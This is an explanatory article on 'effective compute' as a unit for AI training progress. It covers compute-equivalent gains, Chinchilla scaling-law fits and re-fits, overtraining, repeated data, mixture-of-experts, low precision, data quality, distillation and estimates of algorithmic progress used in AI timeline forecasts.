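# Effective compute: putting pretraining, reinforcement learning and algorithmic gains into one unit

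## What effective compute means and where the idea came from

Effective compute measures how much training has gone into an AI model when hardware and methods both keep changing. It is the amount of computation that developers would have needed to reach the model's performance with a stated, usually older, method. If a laboratory uses one unit of computation to train a model this year, and last year's methods would have needed five units to produce an equally good model, the new model has five units of effective compute relative to last year's methods.

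The models discussed here are neural networks, today mostly language models. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion of them. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, a training program adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. Loss measures how bad those predictions are, so lower is better. Post-training is all the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), one kind of post-training, the model attempts a task and the training program adjusts it to make the attempts that earn reward more likely. Often a program assigns the reward by checking the answer. Loss means little to a user, so researchers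 also run benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Because the numbers are unwieldy, people in the field talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a ratio of roughly 10,000, or about four OOMs. A factor of three is about half an OOM.

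### The gap between two curves

A reference recipe is a fixed combination of algorithms, data and training procedure. If we use it to train a series of increasingly large models and plot each model's performance against the logarithm of its training compute, the points often fall near a straight line over a limited range. If we then improve the recipe, for example with a better filter for the training text, and repeat the series, the new points lie above and to the left of the old line, because each level of performance now takes less compute.

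Effective compute comes from reading that gap sideways. The vertical gap is in points on some test, and points on different tests do not compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ask how ten per cent greater accuracy on a mathematics benchmark compares with ten per cent on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The horizontal gap is a ratio of compute whatever the test. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and laboratories often say "compute multiplier" for the same thing. To find it, measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C* and no improvement. Then measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same *C* and the improvement. Estimate *C′*, the compute that would reach *p\** without the improvement. The CEG is *C′/C*, and effective compute follows from it:

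$$\text{effective compute} = \text{CEG} \times C$$

Davidson and colleagues require both models to be compute-optimal, meaning that each performs as well as its compute allows. Without that condition, part of the measured gain might come only from fixing a baseline that used its compute inefficiently.

A little algebra shows where the multiplier comes from. Let the reference recipe score $a + b\log_{10}C$, so that *b* is the number of points that each OOM of compute buys, and let the improvement add *d* points at every scale. The old recipe catches up when $b\log_{10}(C'/C) = d$, and so

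$$\text{CEG} = 10^{d/b}$$

If using 10 times as much compute raises the score by 10 points and the improvement raises it by 7, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^0.7, or about 5. A run of 10^25 FLOP then has about 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP relative to the old recipe, though its electricity bill is still for 10^25 FLOP.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Over the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that compounds to a factor of about 80. Multiplying this by the 10,000-fold growth in physical compute gives GPT-4 about 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude.

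A single multiplier works here only because the two curves are assumed to be parallel, which makes the gain *d* the same at every scale. If the improved recipe has the steeper curve, the gap widens as compute grows, and a CEG measured on small models is too low for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds this for the move to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

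Using parallel curves also treats reaching an old level of performance with less compute as the same thing as reaching a new level with the same compute. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, achieves the first without the second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives an example in its newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with much less, which moves the curve left, but it does not let anyone reach higher abilities with another 10^25 FLOP. The apparent reduction in compute also depends on the accounting, because people usually count the small model's compute but not the stronger model's.

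### The AlexNet measurement

Calculating a CEG requires choosing a measure of performance, a reference recipe and a scale at which to compare the curves. Hernandez and Brown (2020) stated their choices explicitly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and their data show roughly how much each choice matters.

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of test pictures from the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later classifiers from scratch, mostly from open-source code, until each one reached that accuracy. They calculated the FLOP used in training by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the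 data and by the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less compute in total. Across the best models from 2012 to 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. The original Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

This procedure measures the fall in compute at fixed performance, whereas the four steps above use the rise in performance at fixed compute. Both methods give the same ratio when the curves are parallel.

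The saving is very different when measured on another task. In translation, the Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every six months. For language modelling, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a halving time of about eight months since 2012.

The reference recipe also affects the measured gain, sometimes through small details. AlexNet had already reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if its developers had stopped there. They also smoothed the newer models' learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final performance.

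Their data suggest that the third choice matters less. They repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, and found that the compute needed halved every 17 months. They were surprised that this was almost the same rate as before. Both accuracy targets use the same set of images, though, so the agreement is weak evidence about anything else.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by 2018 the most efficient classifier needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective training compute". To interpret this figure, they imagine scaling up the models of 2012 until they match those of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They first considered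 asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

They call this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, which is understandable because the 300,000 describes the largest runs of any kind, including game-playing systems, while the 25 comes only from image classifiers. They thought 25 was, if anything, too low because it leaves out the inventions that first made an ability possible. They guessed that simply scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute or worse.

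### Effective FLOP in timeline forecasts

Forecasters adopted the unit because it turns the question of when a given kind of AI will arrive into a comparison between how much compute it needs and how much developers will have. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes compute as a concrete proxy for "when". Another reason was the claim, made in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, that the availability of useful compute matters more to AI progress than any other factor. If that is right, a forecaster who can project that availability has most of what is needed to forecast AI progress.

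The arithmetic is convenient as well. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

$$\text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on FLOP}$$

Software here means the quality of the training algorithms, and one FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. A forecaster can therefore add the trend in chip prices from one dataset to the trend in spending from another. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) later popularised this way of counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), with a third part for simple changes that unlock latent ability.

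The first large forecast of this type came in the same year as the AlexNet measurement. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Her hypotheses based on the human brain gave medians between about 10^31 and 10^38. The 2020 algorithms were her reference recipe, and later algorithmic progress would reduce the FLOP needed. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown for the speed of that progress, but assumed a slower rate because ImageNet is a narrow target that many researchers optimise directly.

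That assumption turned out to cause the largest error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson, in which effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, with later data from Epoch AI, in which it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the shortfall was in algorithmic progress, which was roughly 1.3-fold a year in the forecasts and 3-fold in the data. The forecasts had used a multiplier taken from a quite different task.

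In 2023 Epoch AI built the distinction between physical and effective compute into a simulation. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* projects how much money a developer might spend on a training run and how many FLOP a dollar will buy. The product is "physical FLOP". An adjustment for algorithmic progress turns this into "effective FLOP", the physical FLOP that the same performance would take if algorithms had stood still. The simulation does this for every year *t* and checks whether

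$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T$$

where *A* is the algorithmic multiplier, *I* the investment, *F* the FLOP per dollar and *T* the requirement for transformative AI with 2023 algorithms. Transformative AI here means AI whose wide deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the first year in which the left side exceeds the right, the simulation counts it as achievable.

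The requirement *T* is based on a method from Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They start from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and data. They extrapolate it to the point where a trained expert could no longer tell the model's work from a human's over a long stretch of text. Epoch bases "long" on the typical length of a scientific paper. It treats the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people who reason.

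For *A*, Epoch AI started from a rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, about 2.5-fold, again taken from computer vision. The simulation multiplies this rate by a "domain transfer" factor to account for the difference between image classifiers and whatever transformative AI will be. The factor came from an internal staff poll. This is an honest adjustment, but it relies on a guess where the choice of performance measure matters most.

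### What reinforcement learning did to the yardstick

Researchers long had one natural measure of a language model's performance, the pretraining loss, and most training compute went into lowering it. That began to change in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for its next model, o3, as for o1. Redwood Research guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that o3's RL run took about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining.

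These are physical FLOP like any others, so they belong in *C*. The CEG is harder to estimate, because RL can raise scores in mathematics and programming without lowering the loss, and an estimate based on loss misses that gain. Redwood Research cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms when measured by loss, but its best guess for useful tasks such as autonomous software engineering is about 4.5-fold. That guess depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks, since competition programming has improved far more than most other tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from pretraining alone, and more than thirtyfold when improvements after pretraining are included.

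Effective compute gets more confusing to reason about when pretraining no longer seems to scale, as Redwood Research notes, and in 2025 there were reports of disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. In the toy case, an OOM of compute added 10 points, so a 7-point improvement had a CEG of 5. If an OOM of old-style pretraining adds only 2 points, the same improvement has a CEG of 10^3.5, or about 3,000. The CEG is higher only because the reference recipe now gains less from extra compute. If the reference curve becomes completely flat, the CEG has no finite value.

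RL also depends on environments, which are collections of tasks and automatic checkers. A company can pay people to build more of them, much as it buys more chips, so they differ from an algorithm that a few researchers discover once. They also don't multiply the value of each FLOP as cleanly as an algorithm does. Redwood Research asks how much of the progress from o1 to o3 was algorithmic and finds the question messy, because the larger run probably needed many new environments and it is unclear how to classify them. Outsiders could settle some of this with data, but Epoch AI finds too little public information on post-training compute to work out even a reliable trend.

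## Converting model size and training data into one quantity

Pretraining is the part of training whose compute outsiders can estimate best, because two numbers that developers often publish nearly fix it: the model's parameters *N* and the tokens *D* it reads in training. The standard estimate is

$$C = 6ND$$

The 6 is the number of arithmetic steps per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which turns text into a prediction, each parameter multiplies one input and the network adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. *CWM* (2025) shows that this pass must calculate how the loss depends on both each layer's parameters and its inputs, the latter so that the layer below can be adjusted. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, like Meta's smallest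 Llama 3 model, therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They left out part of the compute for attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones, because that part is small when the network's width is much more than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. For a network 4,096 units wide, including it would raise the estimate by about a sixth for passages of 8,000 tokens and triple it for passages of 100,000 tokens.

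The 6*ND* shortcut is accurate for ordinary pretraining. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind counted the operations directly for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and every total was within 10 per cent of 6*ND*. But models with the same 6*ND* can differ in quality.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

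$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The parameter term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample of text.

The best split of a fixed budget follows from this. With *C* fixed, 1 per cent more parameters means about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The exchange shrinks the parameter term by α per cent and enlarges the data term by β per cent. At the best split these changes cancel:

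$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* gives

$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Because α and β are close, both exponents are near one half. A hundred times more compute should go toward about ten times more parameters and ten times more tokens.

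Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They spent about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. (The industry's switch to this way of dividing compute comes up later as a historical efficiency gain.)

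The constants they published turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from the coloured dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and the paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the DeepMind team's two other methods agreed with 20. The re-fit also gives about 20. The two sets of constants compare as follows:

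| Constant | Original, unrounded | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, and for runs above 10^26 FLOP the re-fit is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### An overtrained model in compute-optimal FLOP

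The re-fit predicts a loss of 2.022 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is the sum of an irreducible loss of 1.817, a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032. The model's small size therefore accounts for about 84% of the reducible loss.

The run that reaches the same loss with the least compute has the same total of 0.205, but the condition above splits it into 0.105 for parameters and 0.100 for data. Solving these terms for *N* and *D* gives 34 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens, so 6*ND* is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The actual run used 5.5 times as much compute.

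| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Same loss, re-fit constants | 34 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Same loss, original unrounded constants | 29 billion | 1.6 trillion | 56 | 2.9 × 10^23 |

If the reference recipe is compute-optimal training on the same text, this model has 1.3 × 10^23 effective FLOP, fewer than its physical FLOP. By the same calculation, Gopher's 5.0 × 10^23 physical FLOP count as about 2.5 × 10^23 effective FLOP, because Gopher was too large for its training data. Using physical FLOP in a forecast overstates the effective compute of both models.

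The size of the excess depends on the fit. The original constants put it at 2.5-fold instead of 5.5-fold, even though both fits use largely the same experiments. Both also extrapolate a long way, from experiments of at most about 500 billion tokens to 15 trillion.

The disagreement is this large because loss changes slowly with compute, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Along the compute-optimal path of the re-fit, ten times more compute removes only about a third of the avoidable loss. Near a loss of 2.02, lowering the loss by half a per cent takes about 30 per cent more compute.

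### Why developers overtrain small models

Developers deliberately overtrain models, meaning they train them on far more tokens than is compute-optimal for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists ratios of 1.7 training tokens per parameter for GPT-3, 20 for Chinchilla, 143 for Llama 1 7B, 286 for Llama 2 7B and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B.

The Chinchilla split minimises loss for a given training budget, but running the model afterwards also takes compute. Each token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2*N* FLOP. That is 16 billion FLOP for the 8-billion-parameter model and 68 billion for the equally good 34-billion-parameter model. The smaller model takes 5.9 × 10^23 more FLOP to train, but its savings in use make up for this after about 11 trillion tokens. A developer who expects to serve more tokens than that would use less compute overall by training the smaller model.

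Repeated sampling strengthens the case for overtraining. When users let a model try a problem many times, a smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives a method for choosing model size, training length and number of attempts together. When repeated attempts are counted, training on 1,875 tokens per parameter is not wasteful, though it still reduces loss less per FLOP than the compute-optimal split would.

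### Repeated text

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. When suitable text runs short, developers train on it several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. A repeated token takes as many FLOP to process as a new one but improves the model less.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much less. They replace *D* in the law with an effective number of tokens:

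$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R\** a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of new text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than after a single pass over 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues call such differences negligible, which is fair for the loss itself, but a 0.5 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a good deal of compute, as the re-fit shows.

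The newest measurements are less generous. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, first trained models for one epoch on varying amounts of new text, so that they could look up how much new text would match each repeated run. If the answer is $U_{eq}$, a repeated token is worth

$$\eta = \frac{U_{eq} - U}{D - U}$$

new tokens on average. A second epoch is nearly as good as new text, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of the repeats falls to one half after about

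$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, which means four or five for runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs with 300. The 2023 formula does not reach the same point until about 25 epochs. The newer grid uses small models, up to 361 million parameters, so it does not settle the matter for large ones. In a separate set of runs on one billion unique tokens, though, larger models got less from repetition. After four epochs a model with 59 million parameters had the equivalent of 3.4 billion new tokens, and one with a billion parameters had 2.8 billion, while 6*ND* charges both for 4 billion.

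Discounting *D* also fails for some runs. In the 2023 formula, *D′* can never fall below *U*, so repeating text never makes the predicted loss worse than a single pass would. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They get a better fit by leaving *D* alone and adding a penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the unique tokens per parameter. The loss also depends on the order of the text, which token counts don't capture. Training on one chunk repeatedly before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repetitions out.

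### Mixture-of-experts models

For many current models, *N* could mean either total parameters or active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activate 4 per cent or less of their parameters.

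For a mixture-of-experts model, the active parameter count is the right *N* for counting FLOP, but neither it nor the total parameter count works for predicting loss with the Chinchilla law. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, to an ordinary "dense" model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better. A law for dense models would greatly underestimate its performance if *N* were 0.85 billion and greatly overestimate it if *N* were 17.5 billion.

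Measuring the gain directly avoids this problem. Tian and colleagues use the term "efficiency leverage" for a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at equal loss, with dense models as the reference recipe. Here it is just over 7.

In their experiments, that 7 rises with the compute budget and with the share of inactive experts. Earlier work by Clark and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as models grow, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it used the same number of training tokens for every model, which may have held the larger ones back. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes puts the gain at only two- or threefold, though he describes himself as a non-expert and relies on other people's estimates. Converting a mixture-of-experts run therefore requires a multiplier for its particular design and budget. Tian and colleagues offer a formula for this, based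 on experiments with more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. The test run that confirmed it used only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so applying it to the largest runs means extrapolating a long way.

### Lower precision

In *C* = 6*ND*, an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Chips process 4-bit numbers much faster, so developers would like to train with them, but coarse rounding damages learning. Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), treat this damage as a reduction in parameter count, so a model with *N* parameters at low precision is equivalent to a smaller one at full precision. They expected the move to lower precision to stall around 4 bits, because below that a model would have to be more than four times larger to compensate.

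Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, find that low precision does more than shrink the effective model, so adding parameters cannot fully make up for it. They discount the parameters for rounding in the forward pass and the tokens for rounding in the backward pass, then add two error terms that neither more parameters nor more data can remove. Such error can arise when the best value of a parameter lies between two values that the format can represent, because training may keep pushing the parameter back and forth between them.

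The persistent errors limit the conversion. As a 4-bit run grows, its loss approaches a floor above *E*, so its equivalent 16-bit compute levels off. In a test with a 430-million-parameter model, the best 4-bit recipe's final loss was 1.07 per cent higher than the 16-bit loss. Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues concluded that it does not depend on the budget. The newer law fits the data better, but it is based on models with at most 0.9 billion parameters. The scaling law in *Quartet* (2025) implies that 4-bit training might have been optimal for models like Llama 3, but *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that at low precision more data eventually makes a model worse.

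Savings from low-precision training can also be counted twice. Suppose a new chip supports a lower-precision number format, and engineers then adapt the training method until it works on that chip. Byrnes notes that the saving could be classified as better hardware or as a better algorithm. Forecasts that multiply software gains by FLOP per dollar must count the saving only once.

### Data quality

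Every token counts the same in *D*, whether it comes from a textbook or a spam page. The fitted law also can't compare two datasets by itself, because its constants depend on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that even the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data. To measure the CEG of better data, we have to run the reference recipe on both datasets.

Such gains may be most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues this in his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which Epoch AI considers the best case for the position. He notes that developers used to train on barely sorted web pages and now use heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the model to do. He adds that researchers put an enormous amount of work into data, and that Surge AI, which sells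 training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Companies would hardly pay that much for data that made little difference. He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and relied heavily on synthetic text.

The argument helps to explain how the measured gains can be so large when model designs have stayed fairly similar. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. That would compound to a roughly millionfold reduction over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, yet the two networks are fairly similar in design. The similarity is less puzzling if much of the gain came from the training text. Better data would also explain why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

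Epoch AI is only partly persuaded, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Epoch AI attributes some of the measured speed to improvements that grow with scale. The spending shows that better data improve the best models but, as Byrnes says of his own view, not how much compute they save.

Byrnes tries to estimate the contribution of better data using nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about 43,000 dollars to train and nanochat cost 73 dollars, about 600 times less. Byrnes splits the 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for data. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a carefully selected collection of educational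 text. The 8 is a guess, chosen to make the factors multiply to 600. He did not check it by training nanochat on GPT-2's data, which would be cheap and would measure the contribution of the data directly.

A measurement of how much one type of training text helps would apply only to the kind of test used. Educational text, for example, should help more with knowledge questions than with predicting Reddit posts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to scarce English text doubled the number of effective tokens, even on English-only tasks. Filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy.

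### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, which gives the student much more information per example than ordinary pretraining text, where only the token that came next is given. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, Google's language model BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters. By Epoch AI's figures, training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT.

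That looks like a CEG of more than 30, and Epoch AI describes it as a saving of thirty to forty times. The true CEG should be lower, even before we count the teacher's compute. A CEG compares the compute needed to reach equal performance, and BERT's own recipe would have needed less than BERT's full compute to reach 97 per cent of its performance. Because loss changes slowly with compute, the last few per cent may account for much of the compute BERT used.

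A full account has three costs:

- training the student;
- training the teacher;
- running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student learns from.

We can estimate them from the compute used per token. Suppose training BERT takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3. If the teacher processes each of the student's training tokens once, it uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training the student uses 6 FLOP per parameter, but the student has only 60 per cent as many parameters. Running the teacher therefore takes a little over half as much compute as training the student, or about 1.7 units. The total is nearly 105 units, more than training BERT alone. If ten students share one teacher, the total per student falls to about 15 units.

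Whether to count 5 units, 15 or 105 depends on the question. A company that already owns the teacher uses 5 units, but someone asking how much compute the world needed to get the first model of this quality has to count all 105. Synthetic text raises the same issue on a larger scale. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI leaves this kind of compute out of its estimates of training compute, and legal thresholds treat it inconsistently.

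Distillation trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the output of a larger one (the teacher), so it reduces the compute needed to run existing abilities without extending them. A perfectly trained student would give the same answers as the teacher, including the mistakes. Getting a better student therefore requires first training a better teacher by other means. The compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year, and Byrnes thinks the main reason is that the small copies improve each time the largest models do.

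There is a partial exception when the teacher reasons at length. This can give better answers than its quick replies, and a student that learns to produce those answers directly may beat the quick replies too. The extra ability comes from the compute the teacher spent on reasoning, so that compute should also be counted. Plain imitation gives no such gain. A forecaster can use the distillation multiplier to estimate how soon others will match today's best model with little compute, but should leave it out when estimating how good the next best model will be.

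## Measuring better algorithms as a compute multiplier

A laboratory can measure the benefit of a new method by training models with and without it. Outsiders seldom have the compute to do this at scale, so most of them study finished models instead. They record each model's release date, training compute and performance, then estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. This estimate reflects everything that changed apart from the amount of compute. Because that includes better training text as well as better network design, Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

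### Two ways to infer a yearly rate

The older method fixes a level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's. A researcher lists every model that reaches that level, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only those that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and its slope gives the rate at which the compute needed falls. If the line drops by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the compute needed falls about 16-fold a year.

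The result depends on the target level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that if the target is easy, even early models can soon reach it with extra compute, so better algorithms seem to have mattered little. If the target is hard, the early methods might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The method also uses only record-setting models, which often leaves six or fewer data points.

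The other method uses all the models at once. It starts from the Chinchilla law and treats better algorithms as if they multiplied a model's parameters *N* and training tokens *D* by factors that grow every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since some reference date, and the two growth rates *g* are what the researcher wants to know. The researcher puts the effective quantities into the law in place of *N* and *D* and fits everything to the data together. Because compute is roughly 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and it doubles every

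$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

years. To separate the effect of the date from the effect of size, the fit needs small recent models and large old ones. There are few large old ones, since compute and algorithms improved together.

### The 2024 estimate from language modelling

The fitted-law method produced the threefold yearly rate that most forecasts start from. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for over 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. For 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had all the data the fit needs: publication date, parameter count, training text size, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the Penn Treebank or either of two other standard text collections, both drawn from Wikipedia. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, which excludes about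 50 of these.

They tried around 90 versions of the formula, each time leaving out one model and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they settled on is

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

with separate values of *A* and *B* for each text collection and common values for the rest. The irreducible loss *E* is missing because their data could not pin it down, and including it made little difference to the doubling times. The predictions for held-out models were good, with an *R*² of about 0.91.

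By this fit, better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, usually rounded to three. The ten best versions combined give a similar middle value of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With a doubling time of 1.5 months, the compute needed would fall about 250-fold a year.

The interval of the chosen version has since widened too. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, noticed a bug in the code, which turned out not to change the numbers much. Updated data mattered more. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold a year. (The published abstract calls this a 90 per cent interval. Epoch AI's later table of estimates gives the same range as a 95 per cent one.)

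The estimate implies that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for 6 of the roughly 10.3 OOMs of growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) are wary of the 22,000 figure because it extrapolates beyond their data, in which no model matches another with even 10,000 times less compute. That may only be because nobody trained a very large model with the methods of 2014.

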